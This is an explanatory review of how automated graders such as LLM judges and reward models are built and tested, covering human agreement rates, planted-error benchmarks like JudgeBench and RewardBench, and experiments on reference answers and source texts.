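# Can automated graders tell high-quality model outputs from acceptable ones without human judgements?

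## Automated graders and the human judgements they stand in for

An automated grader is a program that scores or ranks the outputs of a language model. Developers use graders to compare models, to pick the best of several candidate answers, and to supply the reward a model learns from during training. People once did most of this work, and it cost much more. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of 1,000 comparisons at about $300 when people make them and $12 when a machine does.

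Automated graders existed before language models could judge text. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier ones, such as BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries, which measure how far an output's wording overlaps with a reference text. These tools are fast and consistent, but they can give a good story a low score, because two good stories on the same theme may share few phrases. Newer graders can work without a reference text, but one that rejects nonsense may still miss a subtle error in a fluent answer or rank good answers in the wrong order.

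### How the main kinds of grader work

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to evaluate outputs. The prompt contains the user's question, the output or outputs to evaluate, and instructions. In single-output grading, the judge scores one output, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise grading, it compares two outputs and picks the better one or declares a tie.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the drawbacks of pairwise comparison and single-answer scoring. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors, so 100 answers to one question make 4,950 pairs. Scoring each answer separately avoids this growth, but it may miss a small difference between two particular answers, and the scores tend to shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise verdicts also depend on the order of presentation. When GPT-4 compared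 two answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question, it gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. Zheng and colleagues propose running each comparison in both orders, counting a win only if the same answer wins both times, and calling everything else a tie.

Either format can include a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria that the grader checks one by one, such as "gives the correct dose" or "warns about alcohol". The criteria are often weighted. Some developers train a model specifically to grade; *FairJudge* (2026) gives Prometheus as an example.

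A reward model produces a number and usually no text. In the standard design, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers add a small layer to a language model, and this layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single score. *JudgeBench* (2024) points out that, unlike pairwise judges, a reward model scores each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score counts as preferred.

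The scores come from preferences. For each prompt in the training data, somebody has marked one output as better than another, and the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from match results, turns these choices into a scale. If output A has score a and output B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used this loss to train a reward model for summaries. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, a − b. Adding 5 to every score therefore doesn't change the probabilities, and a score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself.

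The formula also describes how noisy the choices are. A gap of 2.2 between two scores corresponds to a 90% preference for the better output, and a gap of 0.2 to a 55% preference. At 55%, 45 of every 100 labels favour the worse output, and it takes roughly 400 votes to distinguish the preference from chance with reasonable confidence. At 90%, fewer than ten votes are usually enough. Sun and Shen (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to put outputs in the right order, even if it gets the size of the gaps wrong. This makes the designer's task easier, but the labels are least reliable about the order when two outputs are close in quality.

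### Reference answers, human judgements and objective checks

People often confuse three kinds of evidence about quality: reference answers, human judgements and objective checks. If the task is to write a function that sorts a list, a reference answer is a working function written by a programmer, which the grader can compare with the new one. A human judgement is a reviewer's verdict on the new function, such as "7 out of 10" or "better than the other candidate". An objective check, such as a unit test, runs the function on the list 3, 1, 2 and tests whether it returns 1, 2, 3.

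The field's vocabulary blurs the difference between human judgements and reference answers. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, note that benchmarks for generated text have recorded "human judgment" both as scores and as reference outputs that people wrote. Reference-free grading omits the reference answer but may still use many human judgements. For example, a reward model that sees no reference may have been trained on 100,000 human choices, and its developers will probably test it against more of them.

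A grader built without human ratings can get its standard from different sources. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists AI feedback and task verifiers alongside human annotators and expert raters as sources of preference labels, so a developer can train a reward model without collecting human ratings. One of the judge prompts in *JudgeBench* instructs the model to write its own reference answer before comparing the candidates, but that answer may contain the same mistake the grader should catch.

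### Three tasks of rising difficulty

Suppose a user asks why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains.

The easiest task is to reject a bad output. For example, anyone can see that "Mountains are high and pasta is a popular food in Italy" doesn't answer a physics question, even without knowing any physics.

Subtle errors are harder to find. Suppose an answer says, "Air pressure falls with altitude, so water boils at a lower temperature. At 3,000 metres it boils at about 80 °C, and pasta needs more time." The correct figure is about 90 °C, but the explanation is right, the prose is clear and the answer looks complete. To catch the error, a grader needs the correct figure or a way to work it out, and it has to check the number even though the wording gives no reason to doubt it.

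Ranking good outputs is a different problem. A grader might have to compare a corrected version of that answer with this one: "Water boils at about 90 °C at 3,000 metres, because the air presses on it less. Your pasta is cooking in cooler water, so taste it before you drain it." Both are correct, but which is better depends on whether the reader wants to understand the physics or cook the pasta, and there may be no fact that decides it.

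Graders are often used at this difficult end. In best-of-N selection, a developer generates N outputs from one model and keeps the one with the highest score (Dubois and colleagues went up to N = 1,024), and answers from a single model tend to resemble one another. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a test from two sets of answers. For each of 650 questions, they collected six answers from six models of very different ability and another six from Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. Graduate-level researchers who compared a sample of the answers took 7.3 minutes per pair for the mixed set and 10.4 minutes for the single-model set.

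### Measures of a grader's performance

Researchers call the testing of graders meta-evaluation. One common measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the grader picks the output labelled as better. Random guessing gives 50%, or about 33% if a tie is a third option.

When a grader judges outputs as right or wrong, its true-positive and false-positive rates should be reported together. The true-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that the grader accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. A grader that accepts everything scores 100% on both. If 90 of 100 outputs are correct, this useless grader is also 90% accurate, so accuracy alone can mislead when errors are rare.

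Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings of the same items agree. It is the number of pairs of items that the rankings order alike, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Four outputs make six pairs, so if a grader orders five pairs as a human did and reverses one, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and near 0 for unrelated ones.

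### How often people agree with each other

Where no objective check exists, a grader usually has to match a human judgement, and people disagree. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment in training on human choices, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time when comparing four outputs at once. They noted that such questions have no unambiguous ground truth, especially when the outputs are similar. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other on 73% of pairs of summaries, and the labelers they hired and trained to apply the same standard agreed with them on 77%.

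Two later figures for agreement between human raters became standard, and writers often cite them together although they measure different things. For MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models. Counting ties as a verdict, two people gave the same verdict 63% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In *AlpacaFarm*, one crowdworker choosing between two outputs matched the majority of three others 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Relative to chance, the AlpacaFarm raters agreed much less than the MT-Bench raters.

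The best-known claim for LLM judges rests on the same MT-Bench data. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with humans more than 80% of the time, as often as humans agreed with each other. The exact figures are 85% for GPT-4 with humans and 81% for humans with each other. Both exclude every comparison in which either side called a tie or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were reordered. This cuts the comparisons between GPT-4 and humans by more than a third, from 1,343 to 859. With ties included, the figures are 66% and 63%. GPT-4 still agrees with humans as often as humans agree with each other, but the figure above 80% applies only to pairs on which both sides had a clear preference. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support systems, still uses 63% and 81% as its benchmark for judges released years later.

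Leaving out ties matters because people often disagree about whether two answers are tied. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one saw a tie where another saw a winner. Agreement also depends on the question. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people asked which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56% of the time. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), raters deciding whether a response committed one specified violation agreed 88.9% of the time, and the LLM judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time. A narrow question makes both people and judges look more reliable. The choice of annotators matters too. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that different pools of annotators gave very different verdicts on single items, which a small leaderboard of models can hide.

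Human disagreement limits how often any grader can agree with people. Suppose two people, voting independently, agree on 81% of two-way choices. Then each of them picks the more popular answer at most about 89% of the time, since 0.894² + 0.106² ≈ 0.81. A grader that always picked the more popular answer would agree with a random person 89% of the time, and no grader could do better. It would also beat the human rate of 81% without detecting anything that people miss. GPT-4's 85% is between 81% and 89%, so its lead over the humans is weak evidence of superior judgement.

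Pooling several human ratings into one label can similarly make a judge look better than it is. The judge in *STATe-of-Thoughts* matched the human majority 72% of the time, compared with 56% for pairs of humans, but a majority vote is less noisy than one person's vote and therefore easier to match. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this on three benchmarks of software-engineering texts. It measured how well each human rater agreed with the median of the others and used that agreement as the bar for the judge. The best judges from the original studies fell below this bar overall, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement. Under every criterion, raters also disagreed to some degree on more than a third of the items, which a single agreement score does not show.

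Chehbouni and colleagues object that agreement with human ratings shows a grader is valid only if those ratings are themselves valid. Studies collect the ratings with vague instructions and shifting definitions, and raters can contradict themselves when asked again. I would not conclude from this that human comparisons are worthless.

Noisy verdicts can still rank whole systems correctly when averaged over many questions. The simulated raters in *AlpacaFarm* matched the human majority on only 65% of single pairs, yet the simulated and human pipelines ranked training methods and models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. However, the systems differed widely. Human raters preferred the weakest system to a common opponent 6.5% of the time and the strongest 69.8% of the time.

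The difference in quality between outputs has the same effect on pairwise accuracy. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with humans rose from 70% for the most evenly matched pairs of models to nearly 100% for the most unequal, again excluding ties. Average agreement therefore depends heavily on which pairs are compared.

In a hypothetical test, 70% of the pairs are far apart in quality and 30% are close. A grader judges the far pairs with 90% accuracy and the close ones with 55%. Its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.795, or 79.5%, which looks good and is near the human agreement rate on MT-Bench without ties. But the grader is barely better than chance on the close pairs, and deciding those by coin flip would lower the total only to 78%. If the same grader chooses among answers from a single model, where perhaps 70% of the pairs are close, its overall accuracy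 drops to 65.5%, even though its accuracy on each kind of pair is unchanged.

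## Tests with a known right answer: planted errors and checkable tasks

Human labels are noisiest when two outputs are close in quality, so some researchers test graders without using human labels. They build pairs with one correct and one incorrect output, then count how often a grader picks the correct one.

One way to do this is to take a sound answer, plant one error in it and keep both versions. With the pasta question, the researcher could change only the temperature in the correct answer, from 90 °C to 80 °C. A grader shown both versions should prefer the original, and a grader shown only the altered version should object to it. Because the researcher made the change, she knows where the error is and can check whether a grader that objects has found it.

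The other way is to let a model make its own errors. The researcher takes a question with a checkable answer, such as a multiple-choice exam question or a programming problem with unit tests, and has one model answer it many times. A program checks each attempt, and if some pass and others fail, the researcher pairs a passing attempt with a failing one. These errors are real, but they are harder to describe than planted ones, because the two attempts may differ in every sentence and the program shows only which one failed.

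Both designs test whether a grader can find a subtle error. Neither tests whether it can rank two correct answers.

### Early planted-error tests

In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) measured how detection depends on the size of the error. They started with Korean-language answers that human raters had scored above four out of five. An annotator put false information into 88 of them by altering words, rewriting a sentence or changing the argument of a paragraph. The researchers kept the 54 altered answers in which each of three reviewers recognised the falsehood.

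GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded each altered answer on its own, and the researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the error. GPT-4o noticed 4 of the 7 paragraph errors, 4 of the 13 sentence errors and 1 of the 34 word errors. Claude noticed 6, 3 and 0 respectively. The comparison with the human reviewers isn't quite fair, since they knew which passage to check. Many of the questions also concerned Korean culture, so the models may have lacked the facts they needed.

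Both models did better when they saw the original and altered versions side by side, preferring the original in about two-thirds of the pairs. GPT-4o named the actual error in 26 of the 54 pairs and Claude in 32, but they also invented a false reason in 13 and 16 pairs, respectively. Two reward models preferred the original only 39% and 43% of the time, although with 54 pairs random guessing could easily do as badly. Side-by-side comparison is easier because the grader can find the altered words by looking for the only difference between the versions. Candidate answers in real use are rarely that similar, so the results for single answers are probably closer to how graders perform in practice.

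LLMBar (Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tests whether graders notice that an output hasn't followed its instruction. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 419 pairs of outputs, including adversarial pairs in which the worse output has misleading surface appeal. For example, if a user asks for a two-line summary, the better output might be two plain lines and the worse one an elegant page. In *JudgeBench*'s test of five models on the adversarial pairs, the best model scored 33 percentage points higher than the weakest.

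RM-Bench (2024) varies the correctness and style of responses separately, so a grader sometimes has to prefer a plain correct answer to a polished wrong one. *FastGuide* (2026) describes the worse response as containing a small but decisive error, unsafe guidance or an unnecessary refusal. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 72.5% for GPT-4o, with 91.7% on safety questions but only 63.6% on code. Specialised reward models have since scored much higher. Wizwand's *reward modeling*, a tracker of published scores, lists 96% for a version of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a series of reward models trained on 26 million curated preference pairs.

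Surface cues don't seem to be enough to pass these tests. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) evaluated a grader that compares numerical representations of texts and writes no reasoning. It almost never changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, but it scored 50.8% on RM-Bench and 47.5% on JudgeBench, neither detectably different from chance. A baseline that chose the longer answer did worse than chance because the correct answers were more often shorter.

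### Which kinds of error graders miss

Li and colleagues built a newer test, JUDGEREVA-STANDARD, to separate one kind of error from another. They took questions from medicine, law, mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge. GPT-4o expanded most of the correct answers into short explanations and wrote a second version of each answer with one planted error. There are four kinds of error, with 523 pairs of each:

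- A fabrication adds a plausible but unsupported claim.
- A logical reversal flips one relationship, such as cause and effect.
- An overclaim removes a hedge, so that "often" becomes "always".
- An omission deletes an essential condition, such as a reason not to take a drug.

A second GPT-4o call rated how subtle each error was on a five-point scale, and the first call rewrote any error that scored below 4, up to three times.

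The researchers then gave each judge an accuracy profile of eight numbers instead of a single score. Four give the judge's accuracy on each kind of error. Three show whether its correct verdicts stay correct despite a more polished style, padding in the wrong answer, and a change of order. The last is the share of its correct verdicts that come with a reason identifying the planted error.

On the full set, most of the seven judges scored above 90% on most of these measures. When the correct answer came first, all seven, including the small model GPT-4o-mini, were right on 88% of the pairs. This order helps any judge that tends to favour the first answer, but the result still suggests that most of the planted errors were easy to spot. The subtlety ratings only weakly predicted which pairs the judges would get wrong (rank correlation −0.115).

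The difficulty also depended on which model wrote the errors. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them, accuracy fell by up to 40 points at the same rated subtlety, although the ranking of the judges stayed mostly the same. A judge's 90% accuracy on one model's errors therefore can't be taken as the share of subtle errors it would catch elsewhere.

To get harder pairs, Li and colleagues first collected the 245 that at least one of the seven judges had got wrong. This selection is circular because each judge's mistakes add pairs to the set, and those pairs then lower its score. A judge from outside the seven would not be penalised in this way. GPT-4o-mini scored 12.5% on the fabrications in this set, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

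They therefore made another 139 hard pairs without looking at the judges' mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro added a small flaw to each correct answer and one or two true statements to each wrong one, leaving the main error in place. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts Li and colleagues report for these pairs.

| Judge | All errors | Fabrications | Omissions | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
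| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.3 | 80.8 | 36.7 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3 | 71.8 | 38.3 | 66.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2 | 66.7 | 38.3 | 65.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.1 | 76.9 | 33.3 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.3 | 56.4 | 56.7 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o | 59.7 | 42.3 | 36.7 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1 | 26.9 | 51.7 | 38.8 |

Five of the seven judges, including the one with the best overall score, preferred the answer with the omission more often than not. The individual figures are rough because there are only 30 omission pairs, and none of these judges dates from 2026. A plausible reason for the pattern is that deleting a condition can leave an answer in which no single sentence looks wrong, while the better answer in this set contains a deliberate flaw. A judge that searches for false statements may therefore find one only in the better answer.

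Making the planted errors harder also makes the "known right answer" less certain than in the original pairs, because it takes judgement to decide whether a missing condition is worse than a small slip.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reason

A grader that picks the right answer from a pair gets full credit even if its reason is wrong. Li and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o-mini gave both the right verdict and a supporting reason only 20% of the time on their 245 hard pairs, compared with 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sun and colleagues describe the same problem in generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing. Such a model may cite false evidence, overlook the decisive issue or choose an answer that its reasoning doesn't support.

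Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, built the reason into the scoring. They studied a single error, citing a document that a newer one has replaced. Their material was the index of RFCs, the numbered documents that define Internet standards, whose publisher records which document replaced which. For each of 48 replacements they wrote or matched four answers to a question of the form "As of this date, which document specifies this?":

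- The fault cites the old document at a date after its replacement, and is wrong.
- The control cites the new document at the same date.
- The date control cites the old document at a date before the new one existed.
- The decoy cites an older document that a newer one amended without replacing.

Only the planted fault is an error. A judge that flags every old document will catch all the faults but fail the date controls, and one that flags a document whenever a newer one on the same subject exists will fail the decoys. The researchers count a catch only if the judge identifies the cited document as replaced. In a pilot, one open model flagged almost every old citation regardless of its date, which the catch rate alone would not have shown.

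The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, with any sentence that stated the replacement removed. GPT-5.5 caught 46 of the 48 faults, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 43, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 37 and the open model Gemma 4 26B caught 31. Each judge wrongly flagged 6 to 9 of the 48 decoys and almost none of the date controls.

These are good results for an error that requires comparing two documents, but the judges seem to have relied partly on resemblance between the documents. Every decoy they flagged had nearly the same title as the newer document. When the two titles differed, Claude caught only 7 of 15 faults and Gemma only 2. Resemblance is often good evidence that one RFC replaced another, but it may be less reliable in other collections.

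Counting any objection as a catch would have changed the results very little for faults but much more for correct answers. Gemini objected to 22 of the 48 controls, though it never claimed that the cited document was out of date. Shah and colleagues suspect that the wording of the questions provoked these objections.

The researchers then deleted half the links from an official-looking record of replacements and added a line from that record. For the 24 faults with a missing link, the record wrongly listed the old document as "in force". The table shows Shah and colleagues' counts of how many of these 24 faults each judge caught.

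| Judge | Texts only | With the incomplete record | With the record and a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

With the record, all four judges missed errors that they had caught without it, even though they had the evidence in front of them. Replacing "in force" with the true statement "no replacement recorded" did not help them catch the errors again. The warning helped three of the judges do so, but their false alarms on decoys also returned to about the earlier level. They seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts, without weighing one against the other. The test covers one error in one collection, so it can't show how common this is, but it shows that a judge able to detect an error may still miss it.

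### JudgeBench and a model's own mistakes

JudgeBench is the best-known test built from a model's own right and wrong answers. It draws on college-level exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and JudgeBench kept the questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, after removing answers that had failed the automatic check only because of their format. This left 350 pairs of one right and one wrong answer: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on code. Because the same model wrote both answers, they share a style, and a judge has to use other differences to tell them apart.

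Each judge compares every pair in both orders. It scores a point if it picks the correct answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. A judge that guesses separately for each order scores 25% on average, and one that always picks the first answer scores zero. A guessing judge averages 50% only if it sticks with the same answer in both orders. Order doesn't affect reward models, so their chance level is 50%.

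In the best-known result from 2024, GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a short prompt and 56.6% with a prompt that told it to write its own answer first. The test's builders called the first score no better than random guessing, but that is true only of a guesser that picks the same answer in both orders. Li and colleagues later found that GPT-4o was right on about 61% of the knowledge questions and 63% of the reasoning questions when they averaged over the two orders, but right in both orders on only 51% of all pairs. GPT-4o could therefore detect some errors, but the order of the answers often changed its verdict.

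The rule also affects the comparison with reward models, which scored 59 to 64% in 2024. Llama-3.1-8B scored 41% as a prompted judge, and a reward model built on it scored 62%. The builders concluded that training can turn a weak model into a judge of stronger ones, but part of the gain must come from removing the effect of order.

Scores have risen a lot since then. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 with their reasoning modes switched off. They showed each pair only once, which makes the test easier than it was under the original rule, so the table gives the scoring method beside each result.

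| Judge | Scoring | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Both orders | 56.6% | *JudgeBench* |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Both orders | 64.3% | *JudgeBench* |
| o3-mini, high effort | Both orders | 80.9% | *JudgeBench* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Both orders | 86.8% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | One order | 66.7% | Norman and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | One order | 81.2% | Norman and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | One order | 95.6% | Norman and colleagues |
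| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One order | 96.4% | Norman and colleagues |

The top two scores may be slightly too high. Norman and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, as 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.84 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the two verdicts are equally common, these values correspond to about 94% and 92% agreement, so the percentages in the table probably leave out some unclear verdicts. Even at 92%, a judge that is equally accurate in each order would be right in both orders on at least 84% of the pairs, so the best judges of 2026 have closed most of the gap on this test.

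Small judges still do worse. Sun and colleagues list generative reward models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, that score between 39% and 52% when they must pick the correct response in both presentation orders.

A high score on JudgeBench may also be weak evidence that a current judge can detect the errors of current models. The wrong answers all come from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When the builders made a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. GPT-4o also did slightly worse on Claude's pairs than on its own, which suggests that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to detect. To be as demanding for a judge from 2026, the test would need pairs written by a model from the same year.

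The questions have also been public since 2024, so later models may have trained on them. The JudgeBench paper suggests that this kind of leak may have affected an older test, RewardBench, where the best scores on mathematics and code had reached 97%.

Deliberate distractions can also mislead automated graders. JudgeBench-Pro contains 1,178 pairs with added features that tend to bias them. Li and colleagues found that the share of pairs that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged correctly in both orders fell from 86.8% to 71.4%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it fell from 66.4% to 15.6%.

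### Does a grader need to be able to solve the task?

JudgeBench compared how accurately four models solved its questions with how accurately they judged pairs of answers to them. The overall figures were close, although checking an answer seems easier than finding one, especially when one of two candidates is certain to be right. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly.

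Equal percentages actually mean that the models judged worse than they could have. Suppose a judge can solve a share s of the questions. It picks the matching answer on those and flips a new coin for each order on the rest. Its expected score under the both-orders rule is

s + (1 − s)/4

For GPT-4o, s is 0.546, which gives a score of 66%. Its actual score was about nine points lower, so it didn't make full use of its ability to solve the problems.

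The gap depends on the subject. GPT-4o scored 75% in mathematics, where the formula predicts 69%, but 60% in code, where it predicts 80%. All four models were better at judging mathematics than at solving it, and worse at judging code than at writing it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the programming problems but judged only 64% of the code pairs correctly. This is probably because a mathematics problem often has one final number, which a judge can work out and compare with both candidates. Two correct programs may share hardly a line, so a judge can't check the candidates against its own program and has to trace what each one does.

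Extra reasoning helps a judge most when it can work out the answer, and much less when the answer depends on a fact it doesn't know. When o3-mini moved from low to high reasoning effort, its score rose from 69% to 90% on reasoning and from 83% to 100% on code, but only from 63% to 68% on knowledge. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) shows the same pattern in an 8-billion-parameter reward model that can either score at once or reason first. Reasoning first raised its accuracy from 58.6% to 77.6% on reasoning questions and from 67.9% to 81.0% on code, but accuracy on knowledge questions fell slightly, from 62.6% to 61.9%.

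Some results suggest that a grader can judge answers to problems it can't solve. An 8-billion-parameter model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series scores 80.0% on JudgeBench, averaged over the four subjects, and 89.3% on mathematics. It writes no reasoning, and so small a model seems unlikely to solve competition problems in a single pass. It may instead have learned to recognize features that tend to accompany correct answers. That would work as long as the features still accompany correct answers, but the grader could fail on a model that writes errors in a different way.

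Son and colleagues found that graders can do much worse on hard questions than on easy ones. In their KUDGE Challenge test, graders compare a right and a wrong answer to an exam question in Korean or English. The easy half uses school and college questions. The hard half uses GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, with answers from GPT-4o. Four reward models scored between 73% and 81% on the easy half but between 10% and 27% on the hard half. Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger LLM judge, fell from 77% to 59%.

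A grader that can't tell which answer is right should score about 50%. One that scores 10% picked the wrong answer nine times out of ten, so something about the wrong answers in that set must have led it to rate them higher. Son and colleagues suggest that the reward models were too small for such questions, but small size alone should produce scores near 50%.

### Code, tool calls and mathematical proofs

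Results for code depend heavily on the test and the grader. On RM-Bench, code was the weakest subject for nearly every grader that Sun and colleagues compared in 2026. Their own 8-billion-parameter model had the best code score, 64.6%, but scored 91.4% on safety. On JudgeBench, o3-mini at high effort had already judged all 42 code pairs correctly. A perfect score on so few pairs is weaker evidence than it looks, but it shows that the low scores of small graders don't reflect a limit on LLM judges in general.

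*AgentJudgeBench* tests a related skill, grading tool calls (the structured commands a model sends to other software). On hard requests, six judges that were not shown a correct answer all scored between 77% and 82%, regardless of size. *AgentJudgeBench* attributes this ceiling mainly to the difficulty of the task, although the prompt also affected it when weaker models wrote the calls. Using a larger judge may therefore help little on such tasks.

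Judges are harder to test on mathematical proofs. JudgeBench and similar benchmarks label a mathematics answer by its final result, so an answer that reaches the right number through a faulty argument counts as correct. A judge can often succeed by working out the number and ignoring the steps. This shortcut does not work for a proof, where the argument itself must be graded. High scores on these mathematics pairs are therefore poor evidence that a judge could find a gap in a proof. RewardBench did include pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, but scores on those pairs had reached 97%, and the JudgeBench builders suspected a leak.

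### Correct answers and good answers

In most of *RewardBench 2* (2025), a grader has to score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing earns 25%. The questions cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and whether a response addresses the request. When the benchmark appeared, leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

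Wizwand lists a best overall score of 92.1% on RewardBench 2 but doesn't name the grader. The best listed score for precise instructions, such as "answer in exactly three sentences", is only 57.5%, even though a short program can check many such instructions perfectly. This suggests that a grader with a high average may still be unreliable at simple, mechanical checks.

Another part of the test, called Ties, covers questions with several equally good answers. If a user asks for the name of a planet, "Mars" and "Venus" are both correct, and a grader shouldn't strongly prefer one. Ties is one of the few tests with known answers that compare good outputs with each other, and it does so by using outputs that are equally good.

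Most real comparisons between correct answers involve differences in clarity, emphasis or usefulness. JudgeBench proposes that a judge should first check whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and only then consider style. The benchmark tests only as far as correctness, so a judge could score 100% on it and still rank correct answers at random.

Norman and colleagues' results show that a judge's ability to detect errors may have little to do with its ability to predict which answer people prefer. On JudgeBench, which tests error detection, Llama 3.3 70B scored 66.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4%. On MT-Bench, where human preferences supply the labels, the same two judges agreed with people 84.1% and 84.9% of the time, excluding pairs that people had called ties.

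## Experiments that give or withhold the reference answer

A test with a known right answer shows how often a grader is right, but not how it reaches its verdicts. The grader may have worked out the answer, remembered a fact or responded to the style. To tell these apart, researchers run the same grader on the same outputs several times and change only the other material it sees, such as a reference answer or a source text. Apart from random variation between runs, any difference in the verdicts then comes from that change.

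Even excellent results are hard to interpret when the judges are not also tested without the reference. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) had LLM judges mark answers to trivia questions with the reference always in view. The best agreement with human graders was near-perfect, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93. But the human graders saw the reference too, so both they and the LLM judges may simply have compared each answer with the reference.

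### One right answer, or many good summaries

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe an error that no grader could find in the output alone. The question was how much it typically costs to build another storey onto a home. The system searched for relevant text, found three passages, and replied that they didn't contain enough information to answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it flagged the reply, because one passage gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

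A better judge doesn't make up for the missing text. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them.

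A reference answer can replace the source only on some tasks. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's balanced accuracy as a judge on two of the datasets Kumar and colleagues used. The first has 500 pairs of a correct and a fabricated answer to a factual question. The second has 632 sentences from summaries of news articles, and about half of the sentences contain an error.

| What the judge saw besides the output | Factual questions | News summaries |
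|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| Source text | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| Reference answer or summary | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Both | 0.903 | 0.618 |

On factual questions, the judge did better with the reference than with the source, partly because a correct answer repeats the reference and the judge only has to notice the match. It wrongly flagged 4.4% of correct answers with the reference and about 15% with the source. On fabricated answers, which are a fairer test, the reference helped only slightly. The judge caught 88.2% of them with the reference and 85.0% with the source.

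On news summaries, the reference alone did not help the judge, and adding it to the article made the judgements worse overall. With both texts, the judge caught 93% of errors, up from 84% with the article alone, but it also wrongly flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31%.

A mismatch with the reference is good evidence of a mistake only when the reference covers everything a correct output could contain. The reference answer to "In which year did the war end?" does, but a reference summary doesn't, because its writer left out some of the facts. Suppose an article reports that a factory fire injured three people and closed a nearby road, and the reference summary mentions only the injuries. If a new summary mentions the road closure, a judge that relies on the reference will count that as an error, even though the article supports it.

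This doesn't explain why the judge neglected an article it was given. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short texts is easier than finding the relevant passage in a long one, but they didn't test this. The news result comes from one judge and one collection, though two repeat runs gave almost the same scores.

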